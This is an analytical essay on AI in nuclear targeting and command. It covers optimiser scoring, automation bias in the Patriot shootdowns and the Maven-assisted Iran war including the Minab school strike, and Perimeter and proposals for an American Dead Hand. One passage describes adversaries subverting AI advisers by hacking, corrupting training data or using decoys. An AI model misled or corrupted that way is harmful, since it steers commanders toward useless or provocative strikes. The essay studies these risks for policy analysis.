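Plan C achieves less than plan B and kills more people, so the software can discard it regardless of the weight given to civilian deaths. The choice between A and B depends entirely on that weight, which no amount of data or computing power can determine. Plan A ranks higher if the penalty for 100,000 deaths is below about 2.2 points, and plan B ranks higher if it is above that.

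A hard limit on deaths would still require this judgement. With a limit of 500,000 the software would choose plan B, and with a limit of one million it would choose plan A. Whoever sets the limit decides whether meeting 20 more points of the goal is worth 900,000 lives.

The table also shows that the wording of a goal can determine in advance whether striking ranks above not striking. Not striking scores zero because the goal counts only what a strike achieves. If the score included the chance of ending the war or avoiding a larger one, not striking might rank first. A tool that has to find the best strike will always produce one, so its output is not evidence that the president should order that strike.

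USSTRATCOM listed many measures of a plan's quality, but said it had made no attempt to define an "overall quality objective function", a single score combining them. It left planners to judge the trade-offs case by case. Historically, planners had reported results mainly as damage expectancy, roughly the share of the intended damage that a plan could expect to do. An automated optimiser needs the trade-offs as numbers or rules before it starts. Civilian leaders could inspect and change these, which they cannot do with judgements hidden in an 18-month planning process. But the numbers could also be treated as a technical setting and never shown to a president.

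Predicting an opponent's reaction is difficult in another way. Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline* describes the RAND Strategy Assessment System, an automated war game from the 1980s in which rule-based programs called "Sams" and "Ivans" played the American and Soviet decision-makers. The game could show what would follow if Soviet leaders obeyed a certain set of rules, but not whether they would obey those rules or see a strike as limited because an American planner had called it that.

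*AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay on ethics and nuclear targeting, imagines an AI adviser that recommends a demonstration nuclear strike. The adviser gives the strike a 73.7 per cent chance of deterring the enemy and a 14.2 per cent risk of escalation. The essay argues that such advice misses the moral and political side of war. The probabilities are also too precise. If the true risk of escalation were 14.2 per cent, analysts would need to observe more than 400,000 comparable strikes to estimate it to within a tenth of a percentage point. No country has ever fired a nuclear weapon at a nuclear-armed opponent, so the adviser's probabilities would be guesses.

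### Why the best plan may be fragile

Even when everybody agrees on the goal, an optimiser tends to select plans that look better than they are. Suppose ten plans each have a true score of 50, and the software's estimates typically miss by about 10 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the top-ranked plan will have an average estimated score of about 65, because the plan with the most overestimated score ranks first. With 100 plans the top estimate will average about 75, and with 1,000 about 82, although the plan's true score is still 50. A tool that generates thousands of options therefore needs a second check on the ones it ranks highest.

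DARPA's *SCEPTER*, a current research programme on military planning in general, includes such a check. Its software uses fast, simplified models to search for surprising courses of action. A few of the best then go through detailed simulators and human review. This should catch plans that work only because of a quirk in the simplified models, but not plans that depend on an assumption the detailed simulators share. For nuclear war, the most dangerous shared assumption would probably be about how the opponent reacts.

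The choice of the best plan can also depend on whether a particular piece of intelligence is correct. Suppose plan X scores 95 if a report is right and 40 if it is wrong, while plan Y scores 80 and 75 in the same cases. If the chance that the report is right is 80 per cent, plan X has the higher average score, 84 against 79. At 60 per cent, plan Y is ahead, 78 against 73. A screen that showed only the winning plan would hide how sensitive the recommendation is to confidence in the report. Planners could tell the software to prefer plans that do reasonably well whether or not the report is right. That is often sensible, but people must again judge how much performance to give up for protection against a wrong report.

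Opponents can exploit this fragility. Geist and Lohn report that many experts at workshops RAND held in 2017 worried that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI adviser by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs. One group, which included a specialist in generating realistic fake data, thought that most learning techniques were inherently vulnerable to such manipulation. The group saw some benefit in this, because states could use it to hide their mobile launchers and so protect their second-strike capability. But it is a weakness in a planning tool, because an enemy that knows what the software is looking for can use decoys to lead it towards a useless or provocative plan.

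### Do more options make nuclear war less likely?

The case for tailored options dates from the Cold War. If the United States could have responded to aggression only with an all-out nuclear attack, a Soviet invasion of western Europe would have left it to choose between surrender and mutual destruction, and Soviet leaders might have doubted that a president would choose destruction. Geist and Lohn explain that American strategists therefore planned retaliation scaled to the provocation, hoping to deter small attacks as well as large ones. Geist and Lohn write that a large automatic response may be ideal for deterring a surprise attack but is "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis. On this view, a president with more choices is less likely to kill millions of people for lack of an alternative.

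Critics reply that a plan promising few deaths and a low risk of escalation may tempt a president who would never have ordered a massive attack. Even if the first strike stays small, the opponent then decides how to respond. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* offers some support to each side. In the modelled conflicts it discusses, nuclear use usually stayed limited and rarely brought a decisive victory. It concludes that nuclear war stays limited only within a narrow and fragile range of conditions, where leaders face pressure both to escalate and to avoid catastrophe. However, models are weak evidence of how real leaders would behave.

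Plans for limited nuclear strikes also make warnings harder to interpret. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov dismissed an alarm partly because five missiles seemed far too few for an American attack. An officer whose rival was known to plan small strikes could not rely on that reasoning. The officer also could not tell from a missile's track whether the country that launched it meant to stop after one.

The disagreement is about how often presidents would use the smaller options and how often that would lead to all-out war. Suppose that, in a severe crisis, a president with only a massive option would use it 10 per cent of the time. With limited options as well, the president would order a massive strike 4 per cent of the time and a limited one 20 per cent of the time. If one limited strike in ten led to all-out war, the total chance of all-out war would fall from 10 to 6 per cent. If half of them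 did, it would rise to 14 per cent. The chance would stay at 10 per cent if 30 per cent of limited strikes led to all-out war. In every case, the chance that the president would use nuclear weapons at all would rise from 10 to 24 per cent.

Nobody knows the real figures, and AI could change them in either direction. Geist and Lohn suggest that an AI adviser proven effective could reduce human error and the risk of miscalculation. Software could also plan small strikes that look so precise and limited in their consequences that a president orders them more often. Participants in their workshop disagreed sharply about using AI for such advice. Some wanted to keep it under strictly human control, and others thought that unrealistic.

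The case for limited options is much stronger than the case for producing them in minutes. The pressure to decide within minutes comes from a large attack on the missile silos, when a small, tailored reply is least likely to be relevant. A limited attack would leave most US forces intact, so the president could usually take hours or days to respond. Planners could use that time to question the software's assumptions, compare the plan it recommends with the alternatives and ask what would happen if the United States did not strike back.

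## How people use machine advice in war: Patriot in 2003 and Iran in 2026

Extra time helps only if people use it to check what the software gives them. Two wars offer evidence about whether they do. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft that its computers had classified as missiles. In 2026 the United States used AI to help select thousands of targets in Iran, and on the first day of the war it hit a school. In both cases people had to decide under pressure whether to trust what was on a screen, though neither case involved nuclear weapons, and Patriot ran on fixed rules, not learned models.

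### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer compared each object's flight with criteria that its programmers had made broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

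The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. In principle they could have caught the mistake in several ways:

| Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not answer |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbour |
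| Waiting for the flight path to change | This would probably have corrected the classification, but the crew fired first |

The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without its crew knowing. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, which includes the interceptor's flight. The army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules. Those rules and the crew's training had largely determined what the human in the loop would do.

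On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq. According to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), a newspaper article preserved by the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that the battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and notified a coordination centre, which also designated its path as a missile track. The centre's designation is much weaker confirmation if it started from the battery's label.

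The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Crews shot down two of these aircraft, an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 flights. But on these figures, because flights far outnumbered missiles, the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 objects that crews fired at as missiles. Officers at NORAD faced the same base-rate problem in 1979 and 1980.

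Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which crews would have no time to deliberate, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The encrypted identification system had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The think tank CNAS (2017) likewise attributed the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures.

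### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The US-Israeli war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The main American targeting tool was the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets, and people are supposed to confirm the labels. Maven then ranks the available aircraft or weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and a user can order the attack and watch the result in the same program. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Israel used Maven too, citing five people familiar with the matter.

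When the war began, Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude. Accounts of what Claude did conflict. The New York Times (2026) reported that it did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference may be partly in wording, since a busy staff could easily treat a ranked list of points of interest as a target list. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from this work, after the company refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

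US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed only about 20 targeting staff to match a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

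Much less is known about human review. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order. If 20 people had worked around the clock to review 1,000 targets in a day, one person could have spent about 29 minutes on each target. The real figure could be very different, because the number of reviewers is not public and staff had prepared many of the targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026) for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the time available to check intelligence was "exceedingly small".

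CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but gives no error rates. The public figures are old. Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data published in 2024, which showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since then.

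Maven is a conventional system, but it could become a source of information for nuclear commanders. CSIS calls it a core component of the Pentagon's project to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, and that project's strategy also covers NC3. CSIS lists the combatant commands among Maven's users. STRATCOM is one of these commands, though CSIS does not name it or describe any nuclear use.

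### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (Ardent, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The US military opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026).

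Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a fence, three public entrances and a painted sports field were added between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the compound. According to The Decoder, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

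Commanders did receive a more general warning. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports, citing CNN's sources, that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. According to the sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, which contributed directly to the strike. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, in The New Arab, adds that the alerts appeared in the software staff used to develop targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

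No published official finding has established that AI contributed to the strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. Albergotti's sources said that the military mostly used AI to find moving or unknown targets. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare calls AI's role unclear but also says the school was added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision. By late November, O'Connor was citing media reports, sourced to US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

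These accounts can be reconciled. People could have supplied the wrong label years earlier, and software could then have passed it on in a list that officers trusted too much. In that case, AI would have made it easier to act on a human error.

The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing its investigation. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Cohen writes that a general from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April. His sources said that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry superseded that review. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published the findings. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.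 He is probably right, but that does not establish what the person had checked.

Better use of AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti notes that an internet search would have revealed the school, and that computer vision can compare old and new satellite images. But reviewers commonly ask for that comparison only when they notice something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for one in this case. A much simpler rule, blocking any target whose imagery is more than a year old, could also have worked. The imagery was reportedly seven years old, so software enforcing that rule would have blocked this target until someone looked again.

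### New target options within seconds

In June 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool that aims to produce options even faster than General Cotton's goal for nuclear options. An agentic tool carries out a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for a person's instruction at each one. Tucker also noted persistent concerns about the power and governance of such software.

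As in the Air Force trials, people would still need time to check each option. The step that mattered in Minab was noticing that a building had changed, and producing a list faster does not speed up that step.

An agent could do some of that checking. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare proposed targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Designers could require an agent to run this comparison before it showed anyone a target. This would help only if the agent used information from outside the military database.

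### Experiments on automation bias

Wars are a poor way to measure automation bias because investigators can seldom tell what the same people would have decided without the machine. Experiments can compare decisions made with and without its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and participants' overconfidence also affected the results.

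Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants judged whether images showed enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information. Participants still reversed their judgement in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

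The 2024 figures for Maven show how much such deference could reduce accuracy. An analyst who is right 84 per cent of the time, but always switches to the answer of a tool that is right 60 per cent of the time, will be right only 60 per cent of the time. If the analyst switches in a random half of the cases where they disagree, the figure is 72 per cent. An analyst who can tell when the tool is likely to be right may do better than either alone, which is a good reason to train people on the tool's typical mistakes.

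Both experiments used members of the public in an invented situation, so they cannot show how often a trained officer would defer in a real crisis. They may be more relevant to presidents, who have much less practice with warning data than the officers briefing them. Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew about AI and did not teach them, so their study doesn't establish that a short introduction to AI could make a president more credulous. The difference they found may come from the kind of people who know a little about AI.

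### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Optimists expect software to gather the information and leave people more time to think and confer. Drew Cukor, the first director of the programme that produced Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If a task had to be finished in 100 minutes, halving the collection time would leave about 51 minutes for analysis instead of three. The Tornado case shows that even a short delay can help, because the aircraft was about to change course. Similarly, a president who waits a few minutes after a satellite warning may learn whether the radars confirm it.

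This benefit depends on the deadline staying fixed. The United States chose when to start the Iran war, and no incoming missile forced it to rush its first-day target list, yet commanders reportedly bypassed warnings to save time. The military seems to have used much of Maven's speed to strike more targets rather than to study each one for longer. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that a faster tempo leaves people less time to reflect even when they keep the authority to decide. They present no measurements, but the Iran war fits their argument better than it fits the hopeful view.

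A president deciding on retaliation makes one decision, rather than the thousands made in an air campaign, so the staff cannot use the time AI saves to work on more targets. They could still ask the president to decide sooner. If an assessment arrived five minutes after detection instead of ten, advisers might want the decision five minutes earlier to leave a margin for sending the order. A written procedure could prevent this by tying the president's deadline to the missiles' estimated arrival, regardless of when the assessment was ready.

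Annett and Giordano also worry that AI narrows what people consider by ranking and framing information. The F/A-18 shootdown may be an example, since the coordination centre repeated the battery's mistake. In the Army War College wargame, a team spent half an hour on a flawed plan from a language model. But officers caught the false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983. In the NORAD cases, they had working sensors to compare with the display, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing. People may be reasonably good at rejecting a machine's wrong advice when they have separate evidence, and much worse when the machine is their only source.

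A display can also hide uncertainty. Patriot showed its computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, and an icon alone does not show whether an object barely met the criteria or matched them perfectly. Minab is a reason not to rely on better displays to solve this, because the alerts about old intelligence were already there and senior commanders overrode them. A stronger safeguard would require someone to recheck the information before the software allowed the next step. That is practical for a planned air strike, but in nuclear command such a lock could also block a genuine order.

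### A decision that nobody can correct

Agahi cites Minab as evidence of what could go wrong in nuclear decisions. The comparison is fair for some purposes. Nuclear warning crews, like the Patriot crews, look for a very rare attack among many harmless objects, and launch on warning would give a president a similar kind of deadline. But a mistake in nuclear command could do so much more harm that an error rate acceptable in air defence would be intolerable.

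Let p be the chance that a warning is real, B the loss that acting at once would prevent if it is real, and C the harm that acting would do if it is false. Acting at once makes sense only if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a Patriot crew detects an object that is either a missile that would kill ten soldiers at the battery or an aircraft carrying two people. Counting only lives, the crew should fire if the chance of a missile is above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17 per cent. A president whose submarines can retaliate later gains only the advantage of launching before the silos are hit. If a mistaken nuclear launch were 100 times worse than losing that advantage, the president would need to be more than 99 per cent sure. Patriot was correct in nine of 11 engagements in Iraq, or about 82 per cent, which is above the crew's threshold but well below the president's.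 The ratio of 100 is invented, but anyone who thinks the United States could safely ride out an attack should choose a high one.

A mistaken nuclear launch would also offer no chance to use its results to improve the next decision. Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot and later advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Conventional forces can make that check, though the Pentagon has been slow to publish what it learned from Minab. Once the president had given a valid nuclear order, no higher authority could correct it.

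The Patriot crew had practised recognising threats much more than false alarms, and the British inquiry counted this among the causes of the Tornado's loss. STRATCOM could run exercises on isolated computers in which officers and presidents receive deliberately wrong AI assessments, and record how often anyone objects and how long it takes. Repeating the exercise with and without the separate sensor readings on screen would show how much those readings help people overrule the machine.

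## Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

The tools described so far all assume that a leader will be alive to use them. In the 1970s, Soviet planners began developing Perimeter, which Western writers usually call the Dead Hand, to get a launch order to the surviving missiles after an attack had killed the leadership or cut it off. It is the closest thing in the public record to automatic nuclear retaliation. Published accounts describe ordinary sensors and fixed conditions, so it did not use machine learning.

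### How an order would reach the missiles

Soviet officers feared an American first strike. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the Soviet missile forces' control systems, said in 1992 that he had firmly believed the United States was willing and able to attack first. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of testimony from Cold War planners. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the same researchers that well-informed Soviet leaders did not trust their communications, launchers and missiles to survive an attack and retaliate effectively.

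Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how Perimeter worked from interviews with people who had designed and operated it, and with American officials who confirmed key details. He described these steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a radio station near Moscow. It contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the station to act alone.
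2. Instruments there register whether the link to the General Staff has gone dead and whether nuclear explosions have occurred nearby.
3. If both have happened, the station assembles a launch order and transmits it to command rockets, which carry radio transmitters.
4. The rockets take off and broadcast the order for about 30 minutes as they cross the missile fields. Missiles that receive it can launch without any action by their crews.

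American intelligence watched an exercise of this system on 13 November 1984. A command rocket flew from a test site within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the launch order to a missile there, which launched towards Kamchatka. The exercise showed that the last step worked, but not what would trigger the system in a war, because the General Staff had started the exercise and there were no nuclear explosions to detect.

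### Where people remained

The accounts agree that somebody senior had to switch Perimeter on. They disagree about whether anybody could still stop it after that.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book on Russia's arsenal, describes an early plan for a fully automatic mode. If the leadership activated the system and then sent no order to stop within a set time, the command rockets would launch by themselves. According to the chapter, the Soviet Union rejected this plan because the countdown might be impossible to stop. Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, also said the final step was left to people. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, he described a machine that checked three conditions and then passed the authority to launch to officers in a bunker.

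| Account | Conditions for launch | Who takes the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | System switched on; light, radioactivity and blast pressure | Nobody |
| Surikov, 1993 | Seismic, light and radiation readings; leaders dead or out of contact | Nobody, but the design "was never realized" |
| Blair, 1993 | System switched on; link lost; explosions nearby | A small team carries out "mechanical procedures" |
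| Reference chapter | Leader's prior authorisation; link lost; explosions on national territory | Officers at a command centre |
| Yarynich | System switched on; signs of an explosion; no contact with leaders | Officers in a bunker |

Korobushin and Surikov contradict each other. Korobushin said a system was "in place" that would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button. Surikov said that he and his staff had designed that trigger, and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had turned it down on Korobushin's advice. Surikov seems the better witness, since he was describing the failure of his own project. Korobushin had a reason to make Soviet retaliation sound certain. He brought up the system when the interviewer asked about an American directive on selective nuclear strikes, and he was arguing that such strikes would have been futile.

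Officers therefore most likely kept the final step, but the evidence is weaker than the number of accounts suggests. According to the chapter's notes, there is almost no information about the Russian command system, and the chapter relies heavily on Blair and Yarynich. Several sources that repeat the same one or two witnesses do not independently confirm each other.

It is also unclear how much the officers could have decided for themselves. If the leadership was silent and the instruments indicated explosions, they might have had no other evidence. Blair's phrase "mechanical procedures" suggests a crew following a checklist, who would count as humans in the loop but might never question whether the machine was right.

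### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026 the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published stories about a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises their finding that Russia had greatly expanded and modernised the site. Yesina (2026), *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System*, an article in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, says the reporters used procurement records to trace large deliveries of building materials between 2018 and 2024. It quotes the analyst Jeffrey Lewis, who thought Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. A Norwegian military lecturer pointed to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

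Many news reports described the upgrade as the return of the Dead Hand. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that they were wrong, because Russia never switched the system off. He accepts that the upgrade was significant but sees no sign that the principles of command have changed. He considers a command system that can survive an attack a normal and even essential part of running a nuclear force.

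The one contrary claim comes from one of Perimeter's developers, cited in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026), who says that modernisation has made it possible for the system to proceed without the final human decision once the leadership has activated it in the relevant mode. Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of the Kremlin, but the developer may still be right. Procurement records for building materials cannot settle the matter, because they show a bunker's size but not what its software does. For now, the only support for the claim is one person's word. Even if it is true, Russia may not have chosen to operate the system that way. None of these accounts gives evidence that Perimeter uses AI.

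### Three answers to the fear of a first strike

A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can launch on warning, authorize others to retaliate, or automate part of the response.

The Soviet Union invested heavily in launch on warning. Korobushin said that satellites would detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact and radars would confirm their paths about 14 minutes before. An order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles needed about a minute to get ready. On those figures, leaders who waited for radar confirmation would have had nearly 13 minutes to decide. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast would have left them less time.

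Accounts differ on how far Soviet plans depended on that option. Korobushin said the military prepared only for a "retaliatory-meeting strike", roughly what Americans call launch under attack. Surikov said the basic plan was to strike first. Podvig now says the main plan since the early 1970s was to ride out the attack. He had already acknowledged on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), that American debates heavily influenced the terms in his earlier book, and that Soviet planners divided the options somewhat differently.

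The United States relied more on delegation. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter checked for nearly the same conditions. Delegation keeps human judgement in the process, but it lets more people start a nuclear war, including some who might act wrongly or too soon.

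Automation reduces the number of people who can refuse to launch, but a system like Perimeter can also reduce the pressure to launch quickly. A Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he were killed in the next few minutes. Yarynich defended Perimeter on these grounds. Suppose an attacker thinks that a strike on Moscow has a 30 per cent chance of preventing any reply. A backup that works nine times in ten, and fails independently of the main system, cuts that chance to 3 per cent, so the leader has much less reason to launch on warning.

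The argument addresses only half of the problem, because Perimeter protects the launch order but not the weapons. Korobushin specified that it would launch the "remaining" missiles. A leader who expected to lose most of the silos would still feel pressure to fire early.

The safety of waiting also depends on the triggers failing independently. If the sensors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting a nuclear explosion during a crisis, and the link to the leadership had an unrelated 1 in 100 chance of being down at the time, the chance of both would be 1 in 100,000. But a heavy conventional attack on command bunkers might both shake the ground and cut the cables. If the link were down in half of the cases in which the sensors were wrong, the chance of both would be 1 in 2,000. Requiring the sensors to detect light and radioactivity as well as shock should help a good deal. But when the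 interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he answered only that it was not switched on.

### Whether AI could find the forces that would reply

Countries usually rely on mobile missiles and submarines to ensure that some of their nuclear weapons survive a first strike. If AI let an opponent find them, a country would have more reason to launch early or automate its retaliation. ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI* discusses the possibility that future AI could make the oceans transparent and what that would mean for nuclear submarines.

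AI can help with part of this work, as the American search for moving targets in Iran suggests. Disarming a nuclear power is much harder, partly because the targets keep moving. Half an hour after a satellite detects a launcher that can drive at 30 km/h, the launcher could be anywhere within 15 km, an area of about 700 square kilometres. A new image every five minutes would shrink the area to about 20 square kilometres, but taking images that often requires more satellites rather than better software. A missile from another continent also needs about 30 minutes to arrive, during which the launcher can keep moving.

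The attacker also has to find nearly all of the launchers. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of locating and destroying each one. On average, five would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 per cent, and it rises to only 37 per cent if the chance for each launcher is 99 per cent. Real outcomes would not be independent. One good decoy design might fool the software everywhere, or one stolen set of movement orders might reveal every launcher.

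Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so navies mainly listen for them. AI may pick out a faint engine from the noise of the sea, but only if a microphone has recorded it. Even a low error rate can also produce many false detections. If a search area containing ten submarines is divided into 100,000 patches, software that is wrong about one empty patch in 1,000 will report about 100 submarines that are not there. Repeated listening would rule out many of these if the microphones stayed in range.

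An AI-enabled disarming strike looks very unlikely to work against a large force with submarines at sea, but less unlikely against a small force that seldom leaves its bases. As with the mobile launchers that Geist and Lohn discussed, the defender cannot inspect the opponent's software. A government that overestimates that software may adopt launch on warning for no good reason.

### China's move towards launch on warning

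For decades, China kept a small arsenal and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a shift towards "early warning counterstrike", a Chinese term for something close to launch on warning. Their evidence includes new missile silos, infrared warning satellites and large radars. The arsenal is also growing, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives an estimate of roughly 600 warheads today and around 1,500 by 2035.

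China's silos and satellites are good evidence that it could launch on warning of a nuclear attack, but weaker evidence that it has decided to. Filled silos suit a country that plans to launch before they are hit, but they also force an attacker to use more warheads. China still says it would never use nuclear weapons first, and launching on warning would arguably be consistent with that pledge.

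There appears to be no public evidence that AI has a role in this change. AI could have a role in China's warning network, but the network is so new that it has few recorded false alarms to learn from. Fear of American tracking could be one motive for the build-up, along with missile defence and ordinary rivalry, but the public evidence does not show how much each contributes.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

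In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States should develop an automated response system based on AI, with its decisions set in advance. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises the reasoning. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike, so an attack might cripple the command system before a president could respond, or push the president into a bad decision. If an enemy knew that retaliation would come regardless, it would have less to gain by striking first.

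A stealthy cruise missile could plausibly reach Washington with very little warning. That is a weak argument for automatic launch, because the United States has submarines at sea that such an attack would not destroy. It might lose the person entitled to give the order, but clearer succession, command posts that survive, or limited delegation to officers would deal with that and leave the judgement to people. ChinaTalk's interview includes an argument that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does.

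The comparison with Perimeter also obscures a difference in triggers. Perimeter would launch only after nuclear explosions, whereas a system built to respond within shrinking flight times and launch missiles before their silos were hit would have to act on warning data. NORAD recorded serious false alarms about once every 3,300 hours in 1979 and 1980. At that rate, a 30-day crisis would have a roughly 20 per cent chance of producing at least one. None of the recorded alarms involved an explosion, so a system that required explosions would have ignored them all, but one that acted on warnings might have launched.

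Schwartz and Horowitz list other objections besides the opacity of learned models and the lack of wartime training data. Automated systems can act faster than people can correct them, as in 2010, when trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the deaths from a nuclear launch would be permanent. Hackers might also try to trigger the system, or an enemy might disable it just before attacking. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that AI often lacks the sense of context that let Stanislav Petrov dismiss the Soviet alarm in 1983.

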